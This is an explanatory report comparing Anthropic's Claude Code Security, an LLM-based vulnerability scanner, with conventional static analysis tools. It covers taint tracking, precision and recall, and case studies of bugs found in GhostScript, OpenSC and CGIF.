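# Claude Code Security compared with conventional static application security testing

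## How conventional static analysis finds vulnerabilities and what it misses

Claude Code Security uses a large language model to look for vulnerabilities in a codebase and propose patches. Anthropic released it as a limited preview on 20 February 2026. In *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), the company contrasted the tool with static analysis, which it called "typically rule-based". The developer Siddhesh Surve, in *Anthropic Just Killed Static Analysis*, took the launch as the end of the older scanners. The scanner vendor Snyk replied in *Anthropic Just Launched Claude Code Security* that the two kinds of tool complement each other.

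Static application security testing (SAST) automatically searches source code for vulnerabilities without running the program, usually by applying written rules. Teams can run it every night or on every change, and it points them to a file and line. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, writes in *Source Code Analysis Tools* that these tools scale well and find certain well-known flaws, such as SQL injection, but that others, such as access control and authentication problems, are difficult to search for automatically.

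SAST usually runs alongside other automated tests. Software composition analysis (SCA) checks a program's third-party components against lists of known vulnerabilities. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) tests a running application by sending it requests. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Snyk describes a case in which a SAST tool flags a possible SQL injection, a DAST tool confirms that an attacker could exploit that endpoint, and an SCA tool reports a known flaw in the underlying database library.

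### From source text to a finding

A scanner starts by splitting the source text into tokens. In an example from OWASP's *Static Code Analysis*, the PHP statement `$name = "Ryan";` becomes a variable, an equals sign, a string constant and a semicolon. A parser then arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, in which the assignment is a node with the variable on one side and the string on the other. A rule can describe a pattern in the tree, such as a call to `eval` (a function that executes text as code) whose argument is anything other than a fixed string. The tree omits spacing and line breaks, so the tool reports every place where the pattern occurs, regardless of how the code is formatted.

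Many flaws can't be found by examining each statement separately, because they depend on what happens when the program runs. More capable analysers therefore also build a control-flow graph and a data-flow graph. The control-flow graph links each statement to those that may run next, so an `if` has two outgoing links. A rule can use this graph to check whether a function releases a lock on every path or only on some. The data-flow graph links the places where a value originates to the places where it may end up. GitHub, the code-hosting company that maintains the analyser CodeQL, gives the example `x || y` ("x or y") in *About data flow analysis*. The graph has an edge from `x` to the whole expression and another from `y`, because either may be its value.

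Taint tracking follows untrusted input from where it enters a program (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink). Many static analysers rely on it (GitHub, *CodeQL zero to hero part 2*, 2023). Plain data-flow analysis follows only values that are preserved. If an attacker controls `x` and the program computes `y = x + 1`, that analysis stops at `x`, even though the attacker still influences `y`. Taint tracking also follows steps like this, which alter a value without making it safe. The most common such step in practice is joining two strings.

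In Semgrep, another widely used analyser, a taint rule consists mostly of lists of patterns for sources and sinks. It can also list sanitizers, which are operations that make input harmless, and propagators, which are extra ways for taint to spread. Semgrep's documentation gives the C function `strcpy` as an example of a propagator, since it copies its second argument into its first. The tool marks everything that matches a source pattern as tainted, follows the taint along the edges of the graph, and removes the mark at a sanitizer. Wherever tainted data reaches a sink, the tool reports a finding with a route from the source. This process is deterministic, so the same version of the tool gives the same result every time it runs the same rules on the same code. Snyk bases much of its case for SAST on this property, because an engineer can follow the reported route and verify it.

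The graphs are approximations. GitHub gives several reasons: a library's source code may be unavailable, the function that a call reaches may be known only at run time, and two variables may refer to the same memory, so that a write through one changes the other. No algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every program, so an analyser's builders must repeatedly decide whether to assume a flow that may not exist. Assuming too many flows produces false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that are not real, while assuming too few causes the tool to miss real vulnerabilities, which are called false negatives.

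### From word search to whole-program queries

Not every SAST tool does all of this. Flawfinder, a free scanner for C and C++, does not analyse the code beyond its tokens. It compares them with a built-in list of risky functions and estimates the risk from the text of the arguments, rating a fixed string as less dangerous than a variable one. According to the *Flawfinder* manual page hosted by Arch Linux, the tool has no information about control flow, data flow or types, so it "will necessarily produce many false positives" and miss many vulnerabilities. This simpler approach does let it scan code that does not compile. Microsoft's documentation compares the original idea behind such analysers to opening the code in an editor and searching for names such as `strcpy`.

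Semgrep sits in the middle of the range. Its ordinary rules are syntax-tree patterns that look like the code they match, with placeholders for the parts that vary. Its taint rules work within one function, and only the Pro version follows taint across functions or files. Cross-file tracking works only for some languages, and Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB of memory per core for it.

CodeQL first turns the codebase into a database, as GitHub's *About CodeQL* explains. For a compiled language, it monitors the normal build, copies each source file the compiler processes, and records information about names and types. The database for a Java program has one table with a row for every expression and another with a row for every statement, along with the syntax tree, control-flow graph and data-flow graph. A rule is a query against this database, written in a purpose-built language. For example,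 a query can search for all routes by which a value from a web request in one file reaches a database call in another. GitHub warns that such program-wide tracking takes significantly more time and memory than tracking inside one function and is less precise, so query writers have to narrow down their sources and sinks.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with two tools that work differently. SpotBugs checks compiled Java code, and the other tool, an analyser for C, uses symbolic execution, which works through a program with symbols in place of concrete values. *Memoir* (2026) traces a development from Flawfinder and the similar tool RATS to CodeQL, Semgrep and the commercial products Checkmarx and Fortify, which combine taint tracking with analysis across functions.

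This range matters for the February dispute because several descriptions of SAST fit only its simple end. Surve wrote of "regex-based" scanning, which uses regular expressions, a notation for text searches. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the think tank CSIS, described conventional rule-based analysis as comparing code with known vulnerability signatures. That describes Flawfinder fairly, but in CodeQL the "signature" may be a route through dozens of functions that no person has looked at. Anthropic's term "rule-based" fits both tools, because someone must define in advance what counts as a source, a sink and a sanitizer, and the tool finds only what those definitions cover.

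### One endpoint with two flaws

A small web application shows where that limit falls. The following Python function lets a logged-in user change the email address on an account.

```python
@app.post("/profile/email")
@login_required
def update_email():
    user_id = request.form["user_id"]
    email = request.form["email"]
    db.execute("UPDATE users SET email = '" + email
               + "' WHERE id = " + user_id)
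    return "Profile updated"
```

The function builds a database command by inserting the user's input directly into it, which allows SQL injection. If someone enters `x@example.org' --` as the new address, the quotation mark ends the address early and the two hyphens turn the rest of the command into a comment. The database then ignores the part that limits the change to one account and gives every user the same address.

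Taint tracking catches it easily. The form field is a source, the assignment to `email` and the string concatenation carry the taint, and the command text passed to `db.execute` is a sink. These steps are all in one function, so a tool that analyzes each function separately can find the flaw. If the programmer had put the database call into a helper function in another file, the tool would need to track taint across files. The rule also requires a complete path from source to sink. When a user asked why CodeQL had not flagged a suspicious SQL string, GitHub's maintainers answered that such a string counts as a vulnerability only if it contains user-controlled data and the program executes it.

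The usual repair is a parameterised query, which GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* marks as the good version of its own example:

```python
    db.execute("UPDATE users SET email = ? WHERE id = ?",
               (email, user_id))
```

The database driver now handles the input as data, so nothing a user types can alter the command. An injection rule correctly reports nothing here.

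But the function still never checks that the account belongs to the person making the request. `@login_required` checks only that the person is logged in. User 7 can send the number 8 in the `user_id` field, replace a stranger's email address with their own and, on many sites, then request a password reset. Surve used a similar endpoint, written in JavaScript, as the main example against static analysis. Montana State University's *Insecure Direct Object References* contains a similar example, in which a properly prepared query fetches the account for whatever number the browser sends.

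Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference, a form of broken access control in which the check on whether a user may see or change something is missing or wrong. It is also close to a business logic flaw, meaning code that runs as written but lets a user do something the application's owners did not intend. Semgrep uses two addresses in a web shop to explain why such flaws are hard to detect. Anyone may open `/article/1234`, but only one customer should be able to open `/order/1337`, and the code behind the two pages can look exactly alike. Recognizing that the order page is missing a check requires knowing that an order is private to one customer.

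A custom rule can supply that knowledge. For the email endpoint it would have to flag any database call that selects a row by a number from the request, unless a comparison with the logged-in user's own number comes before the call on every path. To write it, an author needs to state:

- which tables hold rows that belong to somebody (`users` and `orders`, say, but not `articles`);
- how this application refers to the logged-in user;
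- which checks count, since a developer may put the comparison in the function itself, in a shared helper or in the query's `WHERE` clause;
- who is exempt, such as support staff who may edit any account.

All of this is within the reach of static analysis. In *Fine-tuning Semgrep for Ruby Security*, s0rcy (2024) built a rule that checks whether chosen parts of a Ruby application use Pundit, an authorization library. s0rcy calls it "more of a 'rule template' than a complete rule", because every team has to fill in its own details.

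GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* describes a general C# query for this class of flaw, which looks for web methods that take an ID and use it without an authorization check. SAST can therefore find some missing ownership checks. However, GitHub rates the query's precision as medium and includes it only in the extended rule suites, whereas its SQL injection query for Python is rated high and is also in the standard code-scanning suite.

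*False positive* (alensiljak, 2024), a user's complaint, illustrates the medium rating in practice. It reports dozens of probable false alarms from this query and a related one, in a project whose developers had written their own authorization marker and attached it to each function. The maintainers replied that they could hardly see how general rules would recognise a custom system, and that without a better heuristic the user would have to dismiss the alerts by hand. Avoiding these alarms would have required facts about the project that a general rule leaves out.

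Testing the running application doesn't easily solve the problem. Apiiro's *Why DAST Tools Miss Real IDOR Vulnerabilities* points out that a dynamic test has to log in as two users and request one user's records from the other's session, and that most teams configure their tools for a single session. Apiiro sells a competing product, but readers can check its argument against the example above, where every request to the endpoint looks legitimate if the test uses only one account.

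### Precision, recall and ignored alarms

Precision is the share of a scanner's reports that identify real vulnerabilities, and recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that it reports. For example, if a codebase contains 40 vulnerabilities and a scanner makes 100 reports, 30 of them correct, its precision is 30% (30/100) and its recall is 75% (30/40). If the team then tightens the rules and the scanner makes 25 reports, 20 of them correct, precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 50%.

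If somebody needs 15 minutes to check each report, the loose setting costs 25 hours, or 50 minutes for every real flaw. The strict setting costs a little over six hours, about 19 minutes per flaw, and leaves ten more vulnerabilities in the code. Which is better depends on what a missed flaw costs and on who does the checking. (Outside an invented example nobody knows the figure of 40, so researchers measure recall on collections of vulnerabilities that people have already found. And when studies of SAST speak of a "false-positive rate", they usually mean the share of reports that are wrong, 70% for the loose setting.)

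Developers tend to prefer an analyser that is strict about what it reports. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a 2026 survey, cites research by Christakis and Bird in which Microsoft developers said they would accept some missed flaws in exchange for far fewer false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) puts the limit most developers expect at 15 to 20% false reports. Coverity, which turned a research analyser into a product in 2002, reached a similar figure through its customers and described the experience in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*. It aimed for less than 20% and considered more than 30% definitely bad, according to the numbers mb and pm215 cited from that article in *Everyone insane or what?* (2026) on LWN, a Linux news site. The first few reports matter most, because people reject the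 tool if those are wrong.

Large companies sometimes make the opposite choice. Tencent's in-house analyser scans every change a developer submits, and its designers favour recall to avoid missing any bugs. As a result, according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), about three quarters of the warnings in the study's dataset were false. Tencent can tolerate this because a developer reviews every warning and a second person reviews the ones the developer dismissed.

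*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviews 89 papers on how developers use these tools. Over two thirds of the papers name false positives as a recurring complaint, nearly twice as many as name the next most common one, poorly presented output. This count measures how often researchers mention a problem, not how much harm it does. But a developer who has spent hours on false reports will give the next one less attention, and *QASecClaw* (2026) concludes that real vulnerabilities then go unnoticed among the wrong warnings. In effect, false positives also lower recall, because a flaw that the tool reports but everybody skips stays in the code.

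Developers can also dismiss a real vulnerability by mistake. Most tools let them put a finding on an ignore list, which hides it permanently. Flawfinder has an option that overrides all such markings because, according to its manual, they may be wrong.

### Why the rule set decides the result

To find out what causes false alarms, Sajadi and colleagues ran CodeQL's extended Java rules on 167 program versions with known vulnerabilities, picked the ten queries with the most false positives, and examined 500 of the reported routes and locations by hand. In 36.6% of them, the query had missed a check or restriction that made the code safe, such as a test that a file path stays inside an allowed folder. Another 29.4% involved code that runs in a harmless setting, such as a test suite. In 27.6%, the supposedly untrusted input came from someone the application has reason to trust, such as an administrator.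 The few remaining cases came from imprecise handling of concurrency and sinks.

The sample doesn't measure CodeQL's average accuracy, because the researchers sought out its noisiest queries. Most of the faults it reveals are omissions in the rules, and few involve tracking concurrent code. One query, which reports user input reaching a log file, produced 11,613 of the ten queries' 19,456 false alerts. A team could greatly reduce false alerts by disabling that query, without changing the analysis engine.

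Better rules help to a limited extent. The researchers rewrote the queries to recognise the harmless patterns they had found, and the new versions removed 81.8% of the 500 false positives they had studied. But the new versions removed only 15.8% of everything the ten queries had reported, and they no longer detected one of eight known vulnerabilities. Many of the patterns depended on a particular project's own functions and conventions, which is also why a general rule doesn't work for the email endpoint.

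Rules written for one kind of program can also greatly increase recall. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested Semgrep and CodeQL on published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a user's computer. They wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries from 229 of the vulnerabilities, then tested both tools on 217 later ones not used to write the rules. With stock rules, Semgrep's Pro version found 21.7% of these and CodeQL found 13.8%. With the custom rules, they found 66.8% and 75.1%.

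The engines had not changed, so a recall figure for Semgrep or CodeQL measures the engine together with its rule set. However, the held-out vulnerabilities came from the same program as the ones the rules were based on, so the gain might be smaller on other software. When Zhang and colleagues tried the rules on live code, precision was low and people had to sort through a large number of reports. People also have to update such rules as the program changes, and Li and colleagues count that work among the main weaknesses of the whole approach.

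## AI code review before the launch, August 2025 to early February 2026

Half a year before Claude Code Security, Anthropic offered a simpler language-model scanner, a tool in which a large language model reads code, looks for possible flaws and checks whether they are real. On 6 August 2025, the company added security reviews to Claude Code, its command-line AI coding tool (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Developers could start a review by typing `/security-review`, or have GitHub start one for every proposed change.

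The command sends the model a prompt that Anthropic wrote. According to Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, it covers SQL injection, cross-site scripting (an attacker plants a script in a page that other people load), faults in authentication and authorization, insecure handling of data, and vulnerable third-party components. The model explains each problem it reports, and the developer can then ask it to write a fix. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told VentureBeat that the command starts an agent, meaning the model works in steps and uses tools. Nobody defines sources, sinks or sanitizers in advance, so the model has to work them out from the code.

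The GitHub version runs whenever a developer opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before merging. The model reviews the change, adjustable rules filter out false positives and known issues, and the tool posts its comments beside the relevant lines. It analyses only the files that the pull request changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the tool's documentation. This limits the work per review, but the tool doesn't report flaws in code that nobody is editing. The later Claude Code Security reads whole codebases.

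Anthropic ran the GitHub version on its own code and described two vulnerabilities it found, both since fixed. The first was in an internal tool that ran a small web server meant to accept connections only from the same computer. A malicious web page could have bypassed that restriction by DNS rebinding, in which the attacker changes the address behind the page's domain name so that the visitor's browser sends requests to the local server. The attacker could then have run code on the machine. The second was in a system for managing internal credentials. It was a server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Anthropic selected both examples itself and did not publish how many false alarms the tool also raised.

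### Semgrep's trial on eleven web applications

Semgrep, which sells a rule-based scanner and so has a stake in the answer, published such a count a month later. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, on 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code.

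The researchers chose real applications because they distrusted the usual test sets. Practice applications such as WebGoat and Juice Shop are probably in the models' training data, along with published solutions, and some of their file names reveal the flaw. The Python programs in another test set average fewer than 98 lines. The 11 real applications may well have been in the training data too, but no published answers existed for flaws that nobody had yet reported.

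The researchers ran each agent once per application for each of six kinds of flaw, using a short prompt that changed only in the name of the flaw. In it, they posed as a core developer, told the model that somebody had reported several vulnerabilities of that kind in the code, and asked it to find, explain and fix them all. They said this whether or not the application contained such a flaw, which pushed the models towards reporting something. They then examined all 445 reports by hand and tested many of them against the running application.

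Claude Code's 330 reports contained 46 real vulnerabilities, and Codex's 115 contained 21. About 20 of the 67 were of high severity. Precision, which Semgrep calls the "true positive rate", varied widely with the kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 6 / 58 (10%) | 5 / 37 (14%) |
| Insecure direct object reference | 13 / 59 (22%) | 0 / 5 (0%) |
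| Path traversal | 5 / 36 (14%) | 8 / 17 (47%) |
| SQL injection | 2 / 38 (5%) | 0 / 5 (0%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 / 65 (12%) | 8 / 23 (35%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 / 74 (16%) | 0 / 28 (0%) |
| All | 46 / 330 (14%) | 21 / 115 (18%) |

(Path traversal means tricking a program into opening a file outside the folder it should stay in.)

Claude Code did best at finding insecure direct object references, the flaw in the email endpoint that general rules handle badly. It did worst on SQL injection, which taint tracking catches easily. Semgrep concludes that the model is good at context and poor at following data. Its reviewers saw the model lose track of values passed through several files, overlook sanitizers on the server, and mistake fixed text for user input. If that holds generally, the two kinds of tool have opposite strengths.

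The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Ten of Claude Code's 13 correct object-reference reports came from one application, where it made no incorrect ones. Across the other ten applications, 3 of its 49 such reports were correct (6%), about the same rate as for SQL injection. Precision also depends on how many flaws there are to find. Common Python web frameworks build parameterised queries by default, so some of these applications may have had no SQL injection flaws, in which case every report of one would be wrong. Codex reported only five object-reference flaws and five SQL injections. Even a tool that is right one time in five would get five reports in a row wrong about a third of the time.

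Some false reports were still useful. The model often suggested parameterising a query that was already safe, which does no harm and can protect the code against later changes. But in several pieces of browser code, the proposed fix escaped the same text twice and broke a page that had no flaw. The object-reference reports were the hardest to judge. Many looked right and proposed a credible fix modelled on permission checks elsewhere in the application, and the researchers discovered they were wrong only by trying the attack.

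Claude Code's model usage cost $114 for the whole main test, or about $2.50 per real vulnerability. Checking the output costs far more. At 15 minutes per report, as in the earlier example, the 330 reports take more than 82 hours to check, or about an hour and 48 minutes per real vulnerability. That is more than twice the figure for the loose scanner setting in that example.

The researchers also repeated the search for object references with Claude Code on three of the applications, three times each, using the same prompt and code. No two runs gave the same findings, a variation that rule-based scanners don't show. In one application, the model reported 3 findings, then 6, then 11, and the lists only partly overlapped. The main test had found ten real flaws in that application, so the run with 3 findings missed at least seven of them, unless a single finding covered several.

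Results that vary between runs also make flaws harder to track. Many companies feed scan results into a system that closes a finding when the next scan no longer reports it. With a scanner like this one, a finding may disappear only because the model didn't look there, and the same flaw later comes back as a new ticket. Semgrep's researchers suspect that results vary because agents working on large codebases summarise what they have read to make room for more, losing details such as function names and file paths. They did not test this explanation. They also see an advantage in the variation, because repeated runs explore different parts of the code, as a team of human testers would. After enough runs, the same findings start to recur.

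`/security-review` did worse than the six separate prompts. It found only one flaw, a cross-site scripting vulnerability, in the full code of three of the applications. Semgrep describes the command as one for pull requests, so this test used it on far more code at once than it was built for. But Anthropic had told developers that the command would search their codebase, and anyone who took the nearly empty result to mean the code was secure would have been badly wrong.

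Semgrep did not run its own SAST scanner, or any other scanner, on the 11 applications, so nobody can tell whether rules would have found the 67 flaws or how many false alarms they would have raised. Semgrep also could not measure false negatives in applications like these. It withheld the applications' names until their maintainers had dealt with the flaws, so outsiders could not repeat the work at the time.

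### From reading code to checking findings

Semgrep expected better results from agents that use tools and verify their findings, and two large AI companies announced such systems the following month. Google introduced CodeMender on 6 October 2025 in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). CodeMender combines Gemini models with static and dynamic analysis tools to find the root cause of a flaw and write a patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. OpenAI's Aardvark builds a model of the threats a codebase faces, examines new changes against it, and tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment.

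On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, of the company's Frontier Red Team, report that they put the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from the real one, with the latest versions of open-source projects. The model had ordinary command-line utilities, Python, fuzzers, and debuggers, which let a user stop a program and inspect its memory. The team gave it no instructions on how to use these tools and built no special software to guide its search, because they wanted to see what it could do by itself.

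Some of the projects were among the most thoroughly tested open-source code. Fuzzers had run on them for years, using millions of hours of processor time. According to Carlini and colleagues, some of the flaws the model found in these projects had gone unnoticed for decades.

The team concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for some piece of data, because these flaws are easy to verify. The consequences range from a crash to an attacker taking control. If a suspected flaw is real, someone can usually construct an input that crashes the program or sets off an address sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors even when they cause no crash. Semgrep's researchers had no such test for a missing ownership check, which doesn't cause a crash.

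The model reviewed the crashes, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by importance, since many crashes are of no use to an attacker. Anthropic's own security researchers then checked each vulnerability and wrote the patches by hand. As the number grew, the company brought in outside researchers. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher had validated each of the more than 500 vulnerabilities.

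Carlini and colleagues write that they set up this process to keep false positives low, because invented bug reports had become a burden on the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The figure of 500 therefore counts what was left after filtering. They do not report how many candidates failed, so the precision cannot be calculated and compared with Semgrep's 14%. They also do not report the cost or the number of projects searched.

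### GhostScript: a fix that missed a spot

Carlini and colleagues published three of the bugs, chosen to show what they call the "unique advantages LLMs have over other tools". The model needed several attempts to find the one in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. It ran a fuzzer and found nothing significant, then read through the code and again found nothing.

The model then read the project's commit history, the record of changes to the code with developers' comments, and found an earlier security change that fixed a missing bounds check. A bounds check tests that a value stays within the memory set aside for it. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, this one was in the code that handles Type 1 fonts. The model studied the fix, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one without the check. It then built a file that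 makes GhostScript crash.

Security researchers call this variant analysis. When developers fix a bug in one place, they often leave the same mistake in another, and an attacker can learn from the fix what to look for. Rule-based scanners can do the search very well. Somebody who had understood the GhostScript fix could have written a CodeQL query to find every call to that function without the check. The model's contribution was to pick out the old change among many others and work out its purpose.

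Axios presents the bug as found after traditional tools had failed, but the failed attempts in this account are the model's own. Carlini and colleagues do not describe how long the model ran the fuzzer or how well it configured the tool, and an expert with more time might have done better with the same fuzzer. The years of earlier fuzzing on well-tested projects are stronger evidence that fuzzers miss such flaws.

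### OpenSC: an old warning sign

OpenSC is a set of programs for working with smart cards. Here too, the model first tried fuzzing and reading the code, without success. It then searched for functions that programmers often misuse, including `strrchr` and `strcat` (The Hacker News, 2026), and found a place where the program called `strcat` several times in a row.

The C function `strcat` appends one piece of text to another without checking whether the result fits. The danger is easy to see in an invented example:

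```c
char path[4096];
strcpy(path, folder);
strcat(path, "/");
strcat(path, name);
```

If the folder and file name together do not fit in the 4,096 bytes, the last line overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The buffer in OpenSC was the same size, according to Cyber Security News. Carlini and colleagues found that existing fuzzers had seldom run the vulnerable line, because many conditions have to hold before the program reaches it. The model could read the line without meeting these conditions.

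A static analyser doesn't need to satisfy them either. Even Flawfinder would report a call like the last one above. OpenSC's developers knew this. When Malcolm (2026) raised the three bugs on an open-source security mailing list, in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Schwartz (2026) replied with a line from the pull request that changed the code: "The strcat is a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs." (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) The pull request replaced `strcat` with `strlcat`, which takes the buffer's size into account.

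Schwartz concluded that the OpenSC developers saw no real flaw and made the change only to stop the stream of reports. This is a guess about their motives, and it conflicts with Anthropic's statement that people had validated every bug. An input that overflows the buffer would prove that the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues describe such an input for GhostScript and for the third bug, in CGIF, but not for OpenSC.

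A rule-based scanner may therefore have flagged the line years earlier, and somebody may have dismissed the warning as one of many. In that case, the model's contribution would have been triage, which means deciding which findings are real and which to fix first. It would have picked out one dangerous `strcat` among many mostly harmless ones. This would be valuable because developers ignore so many warnings, but it would differ from finding a flaw that rules can't express.

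### CGIF: an overflow that full coverage can miss

CGIF is a library for creating GIF images, and its bug is the most interesting of the three because it depends on how GIF compresses a picture. The compression method, LZW, builds a dictionary of pixel sequences, starting with one entry for each colour. The encoder reads pixels until it has a sequence that isn't in the dictionary, writes the code for the part that was already there, and adds the new sequence as an entry. When pixel sequences repeat, one code can stand for many pixels, so the output is smaller than the input.

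The dictionary has a maximum size, 4,096 entries in GIF. When it is full, the encoder writes a "clear" code and starts over with only the colours.

CGIF reserved memory for the output before compressing the picture. According to Anthropic's record of the bug, *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), the programmer had allowed for a clear code at the start, one code for every pixel, and a final code to mark the end, but had forgotten the clear codes that follow each time the dictionary fills up. This normally does no damage because most pictures need far fewer codes than the maximum of one per pixel, leaving room for the extra clear codes.

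For a picture with 40,000 pixels and 256 colours, CGIF reserves room for 40,002 codes. The colours and two special codes occupy 258 dictionary entries, which leaves 3,838 for new sequences. Each code the encoder writes uses up one of these, so the dictionary fills up after about 3,838 codes. If no pair of neighbouring pixels recurs before the next reset, every code covers only one pixel. The encoder then writes 40,000 codes, plus the two at the start and end and about ten clear codes that reset the dictionary. The last ten or so codes overflow the reserved memory. In general, the overflow happens only if the encoder resets the dictionary more times than it saves codes through repetition.

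Fuzzers rarely produce such a picture, and the usual measures of thorough testing, line coverage and branch coverage, don't reveal that it is missing. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that have run during testing, and branch coverage is the share of its decisions that have gone each possible way. Any picture varied enough to fill the dictionary makes the encoder run the line that writes the clear code, so a tester can reach 100% on both measures with a few ordinary pictures and never cause an overflow. Carlini and colleagues make this point when they write that the bug "requires a very specific sequence of operations".

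Coverage-guided fuzzers, the most widely used kind, keep inputs that reach new code and change them further. After one input has triggered a reset, another that repeats itself slightly less runs exactly the same lines, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it. Nothing steers the fuzzer towards a picture with almost no repetition. Random pixels don't work either. With 256 colours there are 65,536 possible pairs, and in a random picture roughly 110 of the pairs between one reset and the next will already be in the dictionary, so the encoder saves about 110 codes for each clear code it adds. Someone who knows LZW can instead arrange the pixels so that no pair recurs too early.

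According to Carlini and colleagues, the model recognised that the size calculation left out the clear codes, and it produced an image that proved the overflow. This proof surprised them more than the discovery of the bug did.

In its own record, Anthropic credits a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and states that the model found the bug by static analysis (here, reading the code without running it) and that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. The two accounts agree on the cause, and the library's developer accepted a fix, so there is little doubt that the bug is real. But one account must be wrong, or at least out of date, about the proof, which was the main reason for presenting this bug. According to the record, the model found the bug on 18 December 2025, and Anthropic reported it on 19 January 2026, the day the patch came out.

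Rule-based scanners would probably have struggled to find this vulnerability. The line that writes the codes looks like any other line that fills a buffer, and the error is in a formula that rests on a wrong assumption about how an algorithm behaves. No list of dangerous functions or untrusted sources covers that. An analyser that tries to prove that every write stays inside its buffer might have flagged the line, though probably among many false positives. These are inferences from how the tools work, since no one has reported running one on the vulnerable version.

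### The missing comparison with SAST

In the announcement, Carlini and colleagues compare the model with fuzzers and, less directly, with human experts, who had missed some of the bugs for decades. They do not mention running CodeQL, Semgrep or any other SAST tool on the projects. Their claim that language models can add to existing discovery tools is well supported for fuzzing. Extending it to static analysis would require scanning the same versions with well-chosen rules and counting how many of the 500 bugs the scan found. Given how the model found the GhostScript and OpenSC bugs, such a scan might have found a sizeable number.

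The 500 vulnerabilities came from a search for memory corruption, which affects languages such as C and C++. The February argument about SAST would mostly concern web applications, business logic flaws and broken access control. Success at finding memory corruption is weak evidence of success on code like the email endpoint, where no crash confirms a finding.

The severity of the 500 is also unclear. For the CGIF bug, the only severity rating in Anthropic's record is Claude's own, "high", and the fields for ratings by an outside security firm and the maintainer are empty. Malcolm observed on 20 February that none of the three published bugs seemed to have a CVE, and that the fixes for GhostScript and OpenSC were in the source code but not yet in a released version. He did not know whether this meant that the maintainers considered the bugs unimportant. It does not necessarily mean that, because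 maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without publishing a notice. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them.

The same ability can help attackers, and Anthropic introduced new safeguards along with the model. Its staff now monitor activity inside the model for signs that somebody is using it for hacking. The company warned that it might block such requests as they happen, which would also hinder some legitimate security work. Carlini and colleagues also expect problems with disclosure. Researchers commonly give a software maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and small teams may not meet that deadline when a model produces hundreds of reports.

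All this work used a general-purpose model in a research setting, with skilled people checking the output. None of it tested a product that developers at a company could run on their own code. Graham told Axios on 5 February that Anthropic was looking for ways to give other defenders the same capability, possibly through new tools. The preview of Claude Code Security opened 15 days later.

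## The launch of 20 February 2026 and the contrast drawn with rule-based scanners

Claude Code Security opened as a limited research preview in the web version of Claude Code. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise and Team plans could apply to join, as could maintainers of open-source projects, to whom Anthropic promised free and faster access. The company kept the release small because a model that finds flaws for a program's owner can also find them for an attacker. Gabby Curtis, its communications lead, told VentureBeat that "we're being deliberate about how we release this".

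Claude Code Security did much more than `/security-review`, which Anthropic had added to Claude Code six months earlier. The new tool was meant for security teams, covered whole codebases and checked its own findings before reporting them.

### From scan to patch

A user starts a scan from within Claude Code. The model reads the code, works out how the components interact and traces how data moves between them. In an interview for *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (Goldman, 2026), Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team said that the model explores the codebase step by step, tests how parts of it behave and follows up leads.

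The model then tries to prove or disprove each suspected flaw. Anthropic calls this "multi-stage verification", but its announcement doesn't specify what the stages are or whether the tool runs any code during them. A second pass can catch careless mistakes, but if the model was wrong about how a library works, it may well make the same mistake again. An outside check is more reliable. Two weeks after the announcement, in a post about finding bugs in Firefox, Anthropic wrote that Claude works best when it can check its work with another tool, which the company calls a "task verifier". A missing ownership check doesn't cause a crash that could serve as a verifier, so the model would have to try the attack on the running application.

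To illustrate how much this step could achieve with an invented example, suppose the first pass produces 100 suspected flaws, of which 14 are real, the precision Semgrep measured for Claude Code in 2025. If the second pass discards 77 of the 86 false ones and mistakenly discards one real one, 22 findings remain, of which 13 are real. Precision rises from 14% to 59%. VentureBeat asked Anthropic for the actual false-positive rates before and after verification, but its article includes no figures in reply.

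Each remaining finding gets a severity rating for how much damage the flaw could do and a confidence rating for how likely it is that the flaw exists. An injection flaw that could expose every account would be severe, but its confidence rating may be low if the source code doesn't show whether a library cleans the input first. Anthropic says it includes the confidence rating because such issues are often hard to assess from source code alone.

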